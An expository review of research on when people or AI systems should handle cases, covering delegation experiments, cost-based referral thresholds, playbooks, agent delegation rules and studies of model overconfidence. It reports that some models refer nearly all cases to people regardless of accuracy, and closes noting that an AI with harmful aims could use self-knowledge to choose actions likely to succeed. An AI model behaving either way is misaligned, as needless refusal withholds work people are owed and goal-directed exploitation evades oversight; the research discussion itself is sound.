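*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments on whether explaining an AI's logic makes professionals better judges of their own ability. In one, 149 German real estate agents either estimated an apartment's listing price themselves or handed the estimate to an AI without seeing its answer, and they did this for four apartments. Half the agents first saw charts of how features such as living space and year of construction affected the AI's estimates on average. The charts did not show how accurate the AI was.

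| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' confidence minus their actual success rate | 43.3 points | 29.3 points |
| Share of apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, agents and AI combined | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The agents who saw the charts were still badly overconfident, but less so, and the combined error fell by 45%. More frequent delegation explains only part of this drop. If the average errors on kept and delegated apartments had stayed the same, the extra delegation would have reduced the combined error only to about €290,000. The agents apparently also got better at choosing which apartments to hand over. For one of the four apartments, they had to decide before seeing any details, and the charts made no difference to the errors on that one. This suggests that the charts helped them recognize the apartments they would misprice, rather than teaching them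 to price apartments.

The other experiment recruited 200 finance and insurance workers to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. Explanations raised delegation from 53.5% to 59.1% and accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%. They also made people's confidence ratings slightly better at distinguishing loans that were easy to judge from harder ones. Average confidence fell from 69.8% to 66.2% on loans that people usually judged correctly, and from 67.5% to 61.0% on the harder loans. This widened the confidence gap from about 2 points to 5, but the gap in people's actual accuracy was 34 points, so their confidence still reflected little of the difference in difficulty.

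The effect appeared mainly among people who thought the AI's logic differed from their own. Seeing an expert system weigh the evidence differently seems to make people doubt themselves. That doubt is useful when they are overconfident and the AI is good, but it would do harm if the AI had learned a misleading pattern. Even with a good AI, some participants lost confidence on cases they could handle well.

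People can also learn by watching an AI at work. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organized 24 quiz matches with 23 experienced players, who formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one type of round, a moderator read clues that became steadily easier, and any person or AI could interrupt with an answer. A wrong answer could lose the team points and shut it out of the question. The human players could mute an AI for the rest of the game, so leaving it on meant trusting it to answer unchecked.

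The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on throughout. They captured 79% of the gain available to a team with perfect foresight, even though they muted at the best moment only 9% of the time and usually acted too late. This is good evidence that people can tell when to stop trusting a machine, but weaker evidence that they can allocate individual cases, since muting applied to every later question in the game.

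In another type of round from the same matches, people and AI together did better than either alone. The players first agreed on their own answer, then saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then settled on a final answer.

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Players alone | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer on every question | 77.6% |
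| Players after seeing both AIs' answers | 81.7% |

The players saw the AIs' answers, so this is a success for sharing cases, not for delegation, but it still bears on who should decide. When the players and the AIs disagreed, the AIs' confidence scores were almost useless for telling who was right, so software that relied on those scores would have struggled. The players, however, quickly got better at choosing between the two AIs when their answers differed, and their success rate rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. They were experts in their own field and could watch each AI fail on particular topics, which may be why they learned more than the online workers who sorted photographs. But the question writers deliberately targeted AI weaknesses, and the AIs ran on models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Players would probably add less to a current model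 on ordinary questions.

Another option is to leave people's delegation habits alone and change the AI. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people delegate by category, because they treat cases that look alike to them the same way. The AI should therefore be good at the categories people will delegate to it. The paper illustrates this with a grid of 16 equally likely cases, where the person can see only a case's row and the AI can see only its column. Each number in the grid is the correct answer for that case, which could be the most a shopper should pay for an item.

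| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row B | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row D | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The penalty for a wrong answer is the square of the error, so each party does best by giving the average of the right answers for the cases it can't tell apart. The person answers perfectly in row C and poorly elsewhere. An AI trained on all 16 cases gives the column averages of 14, 12, 40 and 10, which beat the person's answers in rows A, B and D. Each party working alone has an average penalty of just over 200. If the person keeps row C and delegates the rest, the team's penalty is 54.5.

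The AI's answers are too high for the rows it receives because its training included row C. If it were trained only on rows A, B and D, it would answer about 5, 3, 40 and 0, and the team's penalty would fall to about 5. This AI would do worse than the original if it had to handle every case, but it never receives row C. The person's decision to delegate gives the AI information it could not observe, which is an advantage of human allocation whenever people know things that are not in the file.

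Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best design is computationally intractable in general. A simple alternative is to release an AI, see which categories people delegate, retrain it on those and repeat. This process can settle on a design that isn't the best, although it often came close in their simulations. They also warn that a company trying to maximize how often people use its AI may build one that makes the team perform worse.

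Their theory assumes that people know whether they or the AI will do better in each category, which is the ability most in doubt. The real estate agents are the strongest evidence against this argument. Even with explanations, their combined error was €183,929, far above the €113,524 that the AI would have achieved alone, so they would have done better to delegate everything. Perfect allocation would have reduced the error to €92,450, so the agents could have improved on the AI in some cases but could not tell which. Practice might help them learn this, as it helped the quiz players correct some of their mistakes. But what people learn about an AI can go out of date when its developer updates it. An adjuster who has learned over a year that the AI misjudges roof damage may keep handling those claims herself after a new version has fixed the problem.

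## The case for rules set by people and applied by machines

Deciding well whether a person or a machine should handle a case requires judging how bad each possible mistake would be and estimating how likely a mistake is on that case. People have to answer for the judgment about severity, but software can often estimate the likelihood better than they can. Under the third position, people judge severity and fix a policy in advance, and software estimates the likelihood for each case. An insurer's managers, for example, would decide how much a wrongly refused claim matters but would never look at most of the claims.

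The policy can be a threshold on a score, a list of situations in which a model may act alone, or a set of prepared plans that a supervisor calls up.

### Putting a price on a mistake

A threshold is the simplest policy, and Swedish breast screening has used one to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram. To work out where a threshold should be, suppose that a wrong answer costs L, a person's review costs k, the person is right with probability h and the machine with probability c. If the machine settles the case, the expected cost is (1 − c)L. If it refers the case, the company pays for the review and may still get a wrong answer, so the expected cost is k + (1 − h)L. Referring is cheaper when:

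*c < h − k/L*

Suppose an adjuster is right 85% of the time and a review costs $10. If a wrong decision costs $200, the software should refer every claim on which its confidence is below 0.80. If a wrong decision costs $1,000, the threshold rises to 0.84. A claim with a confidence of 0.82 would therefore stay with the AI when an error costs $200, because the expected cost is $36 with the AI and $40 with the adjuster. It would go to the adjuster when an error costs $1,000, because the expected cost is then $180 with the AI and $160 with the adjuster.

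If the person is always right, the threshold becomes 1 − k/L, the rejection-learning rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that Chow's rule doesn't need exact probabilities. If the threshold is 0.80, for example, the decision is the same whether the machine's true chance of being right is 0.88 or 0.96.

Three of the four inputs can be measured. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates the cost of review by multiplying reviewers' time by their hourly rate. An insurer can estimate h by having senior adjusters recheck a sample of decisions, and can compare the AI's confidence with its past accuracy. But L is a value judgment, because it includes the harm a wrongly refused claim does to a family as well as its cost to the company. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold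 "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that people must be able to change it when the stakes change.

The formula also implies that the threshold can never be higher than h. A cautious manager who set it at 0.95 would be paying the adjuster to review claims that the AI is more likely to get right. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, found such a limit with a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. Sending a set of days to a reviewer made the final decisions more accurate only if the reviewer was right more often than the model on those days, which in their test meant about 93% of the time. When mistakes are serious, measuring h well matters more than agreeing on L. Raising L from $1,000 to $10,000 moves the insurer's threshold by less than one percentage point, while an error of five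 points in h moves it by five.

Different mistakes may also need different thresholds. In Yu and colleagues' main scenario, missing a dangerously warm day counts as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as three times as bad. With a perfect reviewer, the software should send a prediction of "safe" for review if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, but a prediction of "dangerous" only if that chance is above 33%. An insurer that considered it worse to refuse a valid claim than to pay an invalid one would likewise need a lower threshold for reviewing refusals.

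If adjusters don't have time for every claim below the threshold, the software should refer the ones where review saves the most. Reviewing a claim saves (h − c)L − k. Referring a claim with a confidence of 0.75 saves $10 if a mistake costs $200. Referring one with a confidence of 0.80 saves $40 if a mistake costs $1,000, so the second claim should go first, even though the AI is less likely to be wrong about it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes a similar argument about checking language models' answers. In its test, though, ranking answers by the chance of error alone did almost as well on one measure of exposure to wrong answers with a review budget of 20%.

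### Marking where a model may act alone

A policy can also assign cases by kind instead of by the model's confidence. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had people identify the kinds of case on which a model was trustworthy, and let it act only on those. They tested this on content moderation, where there are far more comments than moderators can read.

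Each rule was a keyword. The system reported a comment if it contained the keyword and the model also classified it as toxic. Reddit moderators already use a less selective tool, which can report every comment containing a given word. Lai and colleagues recruited 240 online workers to write rules, half for Wikipedia comments, which the model had been trained on, and half for Reddit comments, which it had not. Most could search for a word and see how the model classified comments that contained it. A quarter worked without the model and wrote ordinary keyword rules. All had to write at least ten rules, and they earned more when their rules reported toxic comments and less when their rules reported harmless ones.

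The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. On Wikipedia, conditional delegation was more precise than either the model alone or keyword rules alone. On Reddit, it beat the model but not the keyword rules, so adding a weak model to people's rules didn't make them more precise. Even when the model reported only Reddit comments that it scored at 93% or higher, about 42% of its reports were wrong, so a stricter confidence threshold wouldn't have made it reliable.

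These results suggest that people can judge how well a machine handles a category of cases, even if they are poor at delegating individual ones. The workers improved on the model although they were not moderators and spent only about ten minutes on the task. But they had an easier job than the people who delegated photographs, because they could read examples and check the model's verdicts instead of judging their own knowledge.

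They were also easy to mislead. Some saw a list of the words the model relied on most, and on Reddit their rules were less precise than ordinary keyword rules. Lai and colleagues suspect these participants adopted words from the list without checking them. One swear word on the list was a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia but a weaker one on Reddit, where people also used it harmlessly.

The design suits moderation better than insurance. The system ignored comments that matched no rule, but an insurer has to decide every claim, so adjusters would have to handle the claims that matched no rule.

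### Calling a play

Thresholds and keyword rules run unattended until someone changes them, whereas a playbook lets a supervisor choose among prepared policies as the situation develops. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, took the idea from sports teams, whose coaches can call a complicated plan with a word or two because the players already know it.

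Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. The supervisor calls a play such as "airfield denial", which the software defines as flying in, attacking and flying out. The supervisor must specify a target, a home base, and staging and rendezvous points, and can then either specify more details or let the software plan the rest. A workable plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections. If the supervisor asks for something impossible, such as a target beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reports the problem.

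Plays don't cover every situation, so Miller also describes policies that state in advance how good or bad different outcomes would be. One system used them to divide battlefield communications capacity according to a commander's priorities. Such a policy serves the same purpose as L in the threshold formula, but for a range of outcomes.

An insurer could use plays too. After a hailstorm, a claims manager might call a "storm" play that lets the software settle roof claims under $5,000 and sends larger ones to adjusters. The manager makes one decision instead of thousands, and everyone knows when the normal policy is suspended.

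Plays can fail because of what they leave unstated. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, observes that a football captain never has to tell teammates not to shoot the opposing players, because they share a background of rules and priorities. Machines have only the background that someone builds in, so a play can produce unexpected results. An adjuster who read that a family's roof had collapsed would call them that day, even if the storm play didn't include that step. Current language models have much more of this common sense than the systems Miller worked with, but a manager still can't assume that a model will make the same exceptions as an experienced adjuster.

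### Who really sets the threshold?

Writing a policy gives people control only if they understand what they have chosen, and a threshold can make that hard to see. Rearranging the formula gives the implied cost of a mistake, L = k/(h − t), where t is the threshold. With the same adjuster, a threshold of 0.84 implies that a mistake costs $1,000, and a threshold of 0.75 implies $100. A manager who accepted 0.75 because it looked close to 0.84 would have cut the assumed cost of a mistake by 90%, probably without realizing it.

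A vendor that supplies a default threshold makes this choice for its customers. The vendor may not know what their mistakes cost, and it earns more from a low threshold if it charges for each claim the software settles. An insurer can keep control by setting L itself, in dollars, and asking how many claims would go to adjusters at several thresholds.

When a language model decides which cases to refer to a person, there may be no visible threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or refer the case to a person. The models received a simple predictor's accuracy on cases of that kind, but no information about costs. The paper then estimated each model's implicit threshold, which is the accuracy at which the model referred half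 its cases.

The last column of this table applies the formula 1 − k/L, since the person's answer counted as correct by definition.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 reviews |

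Two other models had thresholds above 100%, meaning they would refer most cases even if the predictions were always right. A company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would therefore get a much less cautious policy without anyone deciding on it.

Stating the policy in words makes a model follow it more often, but not always. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as a referral and let it reason for longer, it chose correctly between acting and referring 87% of the time, up from 65%. A small model trained to write out the calculation that weighs mistakes against referrals chose correctly almost 100% of the time, as long as it also received the note on accuracy. Newer models probably follow such instructions more reliably. It is still safer to have the model only estimate its accuracy and let ordinary code compare that estimate with the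 threshold.

Updates can change a policy in the same way. If a new version of the AI reports confidence five points higher at the same accuracy, a threshold of 0.80 works like a threshold of 0.75 did with the old version. Vendors regularly update commercial mammography models, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes. The threshold may need to change even when the model does not. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's system live at 12 sites, the data differed enough from earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* identifies the device as another source of trouble.

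Managers should therefore treat L as the policy and the threshold as a number to recalculate. Before installing an update, an insurer can run the old and new versions of the model on the same past claims and see which claims would move from people to the model or back. Keyword rules are harder to maintain because they depend on where a particular model does well, and Lai and colleagues leave open how people should revise them after an update.

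### When is a coarse rule good enough?

A coarse rule, such as sending every claim above $20,000 to an adjuster, ignores almost everything about each case. Whether routing case by case is worthwhile depends mainly on how much a mistake costs. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, an AI that caught half its own errors referred 100 claims and raised the number of correct decisions from 900 to about 924. At $10 a review, preventing those 24 mistakes would cost $1,000, or about $42 each. If a mistake costs $200, the insurer comes out $3,800 ahead. If a mistake costs $20, the insurer would do better to let the AI settle every claim.

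More elaborate routing doesn't always improve on a simple threshold. Yu and colleagues compared a plain confidence rule with a model that used six kinds of warning sign to predict errors. The model was slightly better at identifying likely errors, but its decisions cost the equivalent of 0.57 reviews per day, compared with 0.42 for the confidence rule. Two versions of learning to defer cost more than one review per day, so having a perfect reviewer check every day would have cost less. The learning-to-defer versions were simplified and trained with simulated experts, and the warning-sign model had only about 100 errors to learn from. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 prediction models, the warning-sign model beat the confidence rule on six.

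Learning to defer did beat confidence scores in Mozannar and Sontag's much larger photograph test. Learned routing is probably most useful when an organization has plenty of data and its staff are much better at some kinds of cases than others.

Coarse rules are predictable. An adjuster can plan the week, a claimant can find out in advance whether a person will read the claim, and an auditor can check compliance without understanding the model. Such rules can also add little work for reviewers. *READY or Not* (2026) reports a test in which software sent every case with an indeterminate verdict to a person, however confident the software was. Across 496 policies, this rule sent an average of 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% when the researchers relied on confidence alone. They had expected the rule to waste reviewers' time.

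A coarse rule is also safer when the machine faces unfamiliar cases, because it doesn't depend on confidence scores, which may be unreliable there. Yu and colleagues added a rule that treated any day unlike the training data as high-risk. When they applied their system to ten other river stations, the rule sent every day to review. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers never erred and had unlimited time. Such a rule could overwhelm ordinary reviewers just when the machine is least reliable.

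People can exploit a predictable rule. If everyone knows that software settles claims under $20,000, some people will file for $19,900. An insurer can reduce this risk by also sending a random sample of claims under the limit to adjusters.

Some coarse rules serve purposes other than accuracy. *SCAN* (Tsim and Gutoreva, 2026) proposes that people sort their own tasks into four zones before using generative AI. One zone, called "non-negotiable", contains work such as personnel decisions and ethical reviews, which stays with people however capable the AI is. An organization can write that zone into its routing software. Sorting tasks into the other three zones depends on how much a person knows about the task, so it works only as well as that person's metaknowledge.

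### When an AI agent gives people work

Thresholds and plays depend on people knowing roughly what kinds of case will arrive. But an AI agent with a broad objective can create tasks that nobody listed in advance and hire people to do them. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes rules for such delegation. The rules cover delegation by both people and AI systems, but they also show what a policy set by people would need to contain when an AI delegates.

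Under this proposal, agents would have standing permission for routine, reversible work. Riskier actions would need permission limited to one task and, where appropriate, a person's approval. An agent that delegates could pass on only the access the delegated task requires. For example, an insurer's agent might be free to book a roof inspection for up to $300, and the inspector would receive the address and photographs but not the claimant's medical history. If the agent began to behave suspiciously, the system would automatically withdraw its permissions.

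Whoever delegates a task stays accountable for the result and can't shift the blame to a subcontractor. This becomes difficult in long chains, where an agent hires another agent that hires a person. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human to renew its authority. A permanent record would show who delegated what to whom.

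An agent should delegate only tasks whose results can be checked, and should keep dividing any task that is too vague until each part can be. The agent and the worker would agree beforehand on the required evidence, such as dated photographs of the roof. The agent's side would set the payment aside and release it once the work passed, and a panel of human experts or AI agents would settle disputes. The contract would also compensate the worker if the agent cancels and let the worker renegotiate if circumstances change.

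This design is untested and has gaps. An agent can't pay damages itself, so its accepting liability means something only if a company or an insurer will pay. Requiring checkable results also favors tasks that are easy to check. Photographs can show that an inspector visited the house, but not whether the inspector judged the damage fairly. An agent that kept dividing the job into checkable pieces might leave that judgment out, or make it itself. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that some work is too subjective for precise checks. They rely on dispute panels for it, which are much slower and more expensive than routing software.

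Human approval can fail too. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for approval may start granting them without thinking. They suggest letting routine work proceed without interruption and requiring a person to give reasons only when the uncertainty or the stakes are high. This approach needs its own threshold for when to interrupt a person, and that threshold should account for the attention an interruption takes.

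## Does the machine know when to hand a case to a person?

An AI system that allocates work needs to be less confident on the cases where a person would do better. The image-recognition AI in Fügener and colleagues' experiments did this well and achieved ten of the 12.9 percentage points of possible improvement. Researchers have found much smaller gains with language models, and AI agents have been poor at predicting whether they will complete a task correctly.

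### The most that routing can add

Before anyone builds an allocator, Shi and colleagues measure how much it could gain. This table divides their 3,957 items by whether the AI (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and a committee of three online workers each got them right.

| | People right | People wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.8% | 15.5% | 65.3% |
| AI wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Total | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

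As in the insurance example, the opportunity (12.7%) is the share of items that only the people got right, and the risk (15.5%) is the share that only the AI got right. Adding the opportunity to the AI's score, or the risk to the people's score, gives the ceiling of 78.0%, so routing can add at most 12.7 points to the AI's score.

A real allocator will send some of the wrong items to people too:

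*joint accuracy = AI's accuracy + opportunity items sent to people − risk items sent to people*

To beat the AI alone, it has to pick the right party on more than 55% of the items that only one party gets right. That is easier than the 65% needed in the insurance example, because the two parties are closer in accuracy here.

The size of the opportunity depends on how much the errors overlap. If the AI's errors had been unrelated to the people's, the people would have been right on 62.5% of the items the AI got wrong, for an opportunity of 21.7%. The actual opportunity is nine points lower because people tend to get the same items wrong as the AI. The errors of two AIs overlap even more. On the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues kept for testing, a perfect allocator choosing between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 74.9%, compared with 79.1% for one choosing between Sonnet and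 people, even though the people were slightly less accurate than Gemini.

### Three tests on language models

The most encouraging result comes from a fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which an AI and online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI searched the web and produced 50 verdicts on each sentence. Its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that agreed with the most common one. When that share was 62% or less, the workers' majority verdict replaced the AI's. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, even though the workers alone scored 80.6%.

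The gain from any such rule is easy to calculate:

*gain = share of cases referred × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)*

The AI referred 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total, to people. People got 71.3% of those right and the AI 60.5%, so referring them raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because accuracy peaked around there on the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain didn't depend on that exact threshold.

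When Jain and colleagues then showed workers the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, joint accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of this increase may come from practice, since workers from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, more practiced workers brought joint accuracy to 90.3% without any help, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Still, when the researchers ran both versions at the same time with separate groups, individual workers got 73.3% of the referred sentences right with the evidence and 69.3% without it.

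What people see with a referral clearly affects their accuracy. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet. The share of Sonnet's errors that people corrected fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, although the researchers could not confirm that they had assigned people to the two groups at random.

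On a wider range of tasks, routing has added very little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and online workers on long documents, graduate-level science, puzzles, factual questions and deception. The best confidence rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four of the 952 test items, which is far too few to rule out chance. People were 19 points less accurate than the AI. They were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items (the opportunity), so they must have been wrong where it was right on about 28% (the risk). To match the AI's accuracy, a router would have had to choose correctly on roughly three-quarters of the items that only one party got right. The rules tested left 93% to 99% of items with the AI.

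Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, but their routers didn't do much better. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence signal, rescaling method and pairing of people with an AI. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination in hindsight, joint accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
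|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Fact-checking | Eight sets of varied tasks | Eight sets of tasks relevant to AI safety |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Most that routing could add | Not reported | 8.9 points | 12.7 points |
| Change from routing | +1.6 points | +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

The last figure makes routing look slightly worse than it was. The average includes weak confidence signals, and it compares each router with whichever party did better on that task, which nobody would know in advance. When Shi and colleagues pooled all the test items, their best rule for dividing them between Sonnet and unassisted people beat Sonnet alone by 0.9 points, but a perfect allocator would have gained about 12 points.

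### Why fact-checking went better

An allocator can use low confidence to identify cases that are hard for the AI, but those cases may be just as hard for people. Xu and colleagues found that on the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, the AI got 37.7% right and the majority answer among people was right on 35.2%. Referring all of these items to people would therefore have lowered the score. In the fact-checking test, however, people did much better than the AI on the cases that were hard for it.

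One likely reason is that people can look up facts they don't know. The other two studies also found gains on questions that required a web search. Routing added 1.6 points in Xu and colleagues' study. In Shi and colleagues' study, it added up to 5 points with Sonnet but at most 0.4 with Gemini, which already got 89.2% right alone. Both teams drew these questions from the same benchmark, so their results are not fully independent.

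Discrimination also varied between tasks. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's scored 0.68, which is useful but far from reliable. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, every confidence measure scored about 0.5.

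Tasks about safety and deception, where people most want a human check, seem to be especially hard to route. Shi and colleagues asked people and AIs whether a household robot should carry out various tasks. On one set of tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, so a router that measured its consistency couldn't detect that a person was needed. Across the robot tasks and two tests of deception, this router and two others that chose by reading the question all missed the same 59% of the errors that people could have corrected. On the other five sets of tasks, all three missed the same 3%.

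A router that covers many tasks also needs its confidence scores to mean the same thing on each. Shi and colleagues rescaled the scores to match actual accuracy better overall, but within individual sets of tasks the scores were still off by 14 to 18 points on average. A router using the same threshold throughout would therefore refer too many cases of one kind and too few of another. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem because they had only one task, on which the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated.

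Telling the router what people are good at has not solved the problem either. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people were better at spotting manipulation and everyday fraud, and the AI at spotting technical threats. Shi and colleagues turned such observations into written instructions for a language model, which read each question and chose who should answer. This method scored 4.6 points higher than the AI alone on one deception test but 6.9 points lower on questions about culture. Across all eight sets of questions it averaged about a point lower, a difference small enough to be chance. The rules of thumb from one set of tasks did not carry over well to another.

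### Overconfident agents

An agent can take many steps before anyone sees the result, so it would be useful to know when the result needs checking. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to make 100 difficult repairs to real software. A second agent, built on the same model, then read each proposed repair and estimated the chance that it worked.

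| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The striking gap between predicted and actual success is the easier problem to fix. If repairs rated at 80% work only 30% of the time, software can relabel 80% as 30%. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates in a similar way and removed almost all of the calibration error. But this kind of rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so they separate good repairs from bad ones no better than before. With the AUROC close to 0.5, a company that had engineers check the lowest-scoring half of the repairs would find hardly any more failures than if it picked half at random.

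Watching the agents work did little to help predict whether a repair would succeed. For Claude and GPT, confidence usually fell as the work progressed, but by similar amounts whether the repair eventually succeeded or failed. Asking several models didn't help either. When the three models estimated the chance of success beforehand, they agreed on the likely outcome of 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

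Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs was more promising. In one case, an ordinary review gave a one-line repair an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting review gave it 25%, because another part of the program would still leave out the information the repair was supposed to add, and the repair did fail. Bug hunting raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, but it did not help GPT. With only 100 tasks, these improvements could be due to chance.

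Newer models have replaced all three and can complete more tasks of this kind. A higher success rate by itself narrows the gap between predicted and actual success, because it leaves less room for overconfidence. A narrower gap therefore doesn't show that the newer models are better at recognizing their remaining failures.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) examined how such estimates affect a model's decisions. They offered each model nine coding jobs in a row. A successful job earned $1, a failed one cost $1, and the model could decline any job. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. A model that accepted every job would break even on average, while one that accepted only the jobs it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per job offered.

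Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and began declining about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior, and its profits stayed near zero. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were reasonable given their estimates, so the main problem was the estimates. Sonnet's profits rose mostly because it became more cautious and only slightly because it got better at choosing jobs. An allocator that changed in the same way would refer more cases to people without being much better at picking the right ones. That could still be worthwhile where a failure is much worse than an extra review.

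Barkan and colleagues' other results are less bleak than Kaddour and colleagues'. All the models were overconfident about short programming tasks, but most did better than chance at predicting which ones they would complete. Newer Claude models were better at this than older ones, although the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. On longer software repairs, however, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models trained to reason at length were no better at predicting their success than those that answered directly.

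These weaknesses don't show that people would allocate better. Barkan and colleagues cite work by Trent Cash and others in which language models were generally about as good as people, or better, at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. That work covered trivia and the interpretation of drawings, so it may not apply to long coding tasks.

### Does a model know its own weaknesses?

A model might predict its own success fairly well just by recognizing questions that are difficult for most models. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models can judge anything more specific about themselves. They asked 20 models to predict whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then compared the models in pairs. If models can judge their own abilities, a model that predicts it can answer a history question should be more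 likely to get it right than one that predicts it can't.

In practice, the more confident model had almost no advantage. On most benchmarks, that advantage disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy. The exception was a set of math problems, on which some models solved the problem before judging whether they could. Moran and Whiting conclude that a model's sense of difficulty is about as informative about other models as about itself. In six of seven tests, the average judgment of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own repeated judgments did.

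This may help explain why confidence is a weak guide to when a person should take over. A general sense of difficulty will pick out some questions that people also find hard, as with the low-confidence items in Xu and colleagues' study. But Moran and Whiting did not test people, so the connection is a guess.

Their result also matters less when an AI can attempt a case before anyone decides who should handle it. For most of the analysis, they asked each model for a single yes or no before it answered. Jain and colleagues' AI made 50 attempts at each sentence, and the agreement among those attempts was a useful signal. An insurer could also have its AI attempt a claim many times, since a trial decision costs little and harms nobody until the company acts on it. The lack of self-knowledge is a bigger problem for an agent deciding whether to start an expensive or irreversible job.

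### What would better signals have to show?

Supporters of machine allocation can reply that a model's stated confidence is a crude signal and that better ones may come. Moran and Whiting provide some evidence for this. They built a simple statistical model that counted features of a language model's written reasoning, such as hedging words and signs of being stuck. On three of the six benchmarks, it predicted success better than the language model's own judgment did. On legal questions, its AUROC was 0.79, while Gemini Flash's judgment scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The reasoning therefore contained useful information that the final judgment did not reflect.

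Training could help too. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes work in which researchers rewarded models for assessing their own performance accurately. The models became better at expressing their internal uncertainty. That is only indirect support, because a model can be certain internally and still be wrong. The survey describes models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones as generally weak to moderate.

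Shi and colleagues tried more advanced signals. They read a model's internal activity, trained the model to score its own answers, and trained a separate predictor to choose between the AI and people. None of these methods consistently beat the better party across tasks. But the tests used a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the predictor learned from only 794 questions. Larger models and more data might produce better results. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly, and that an AI with harmful aims could use better self-knowledge to choose actions that are likely to succeed.

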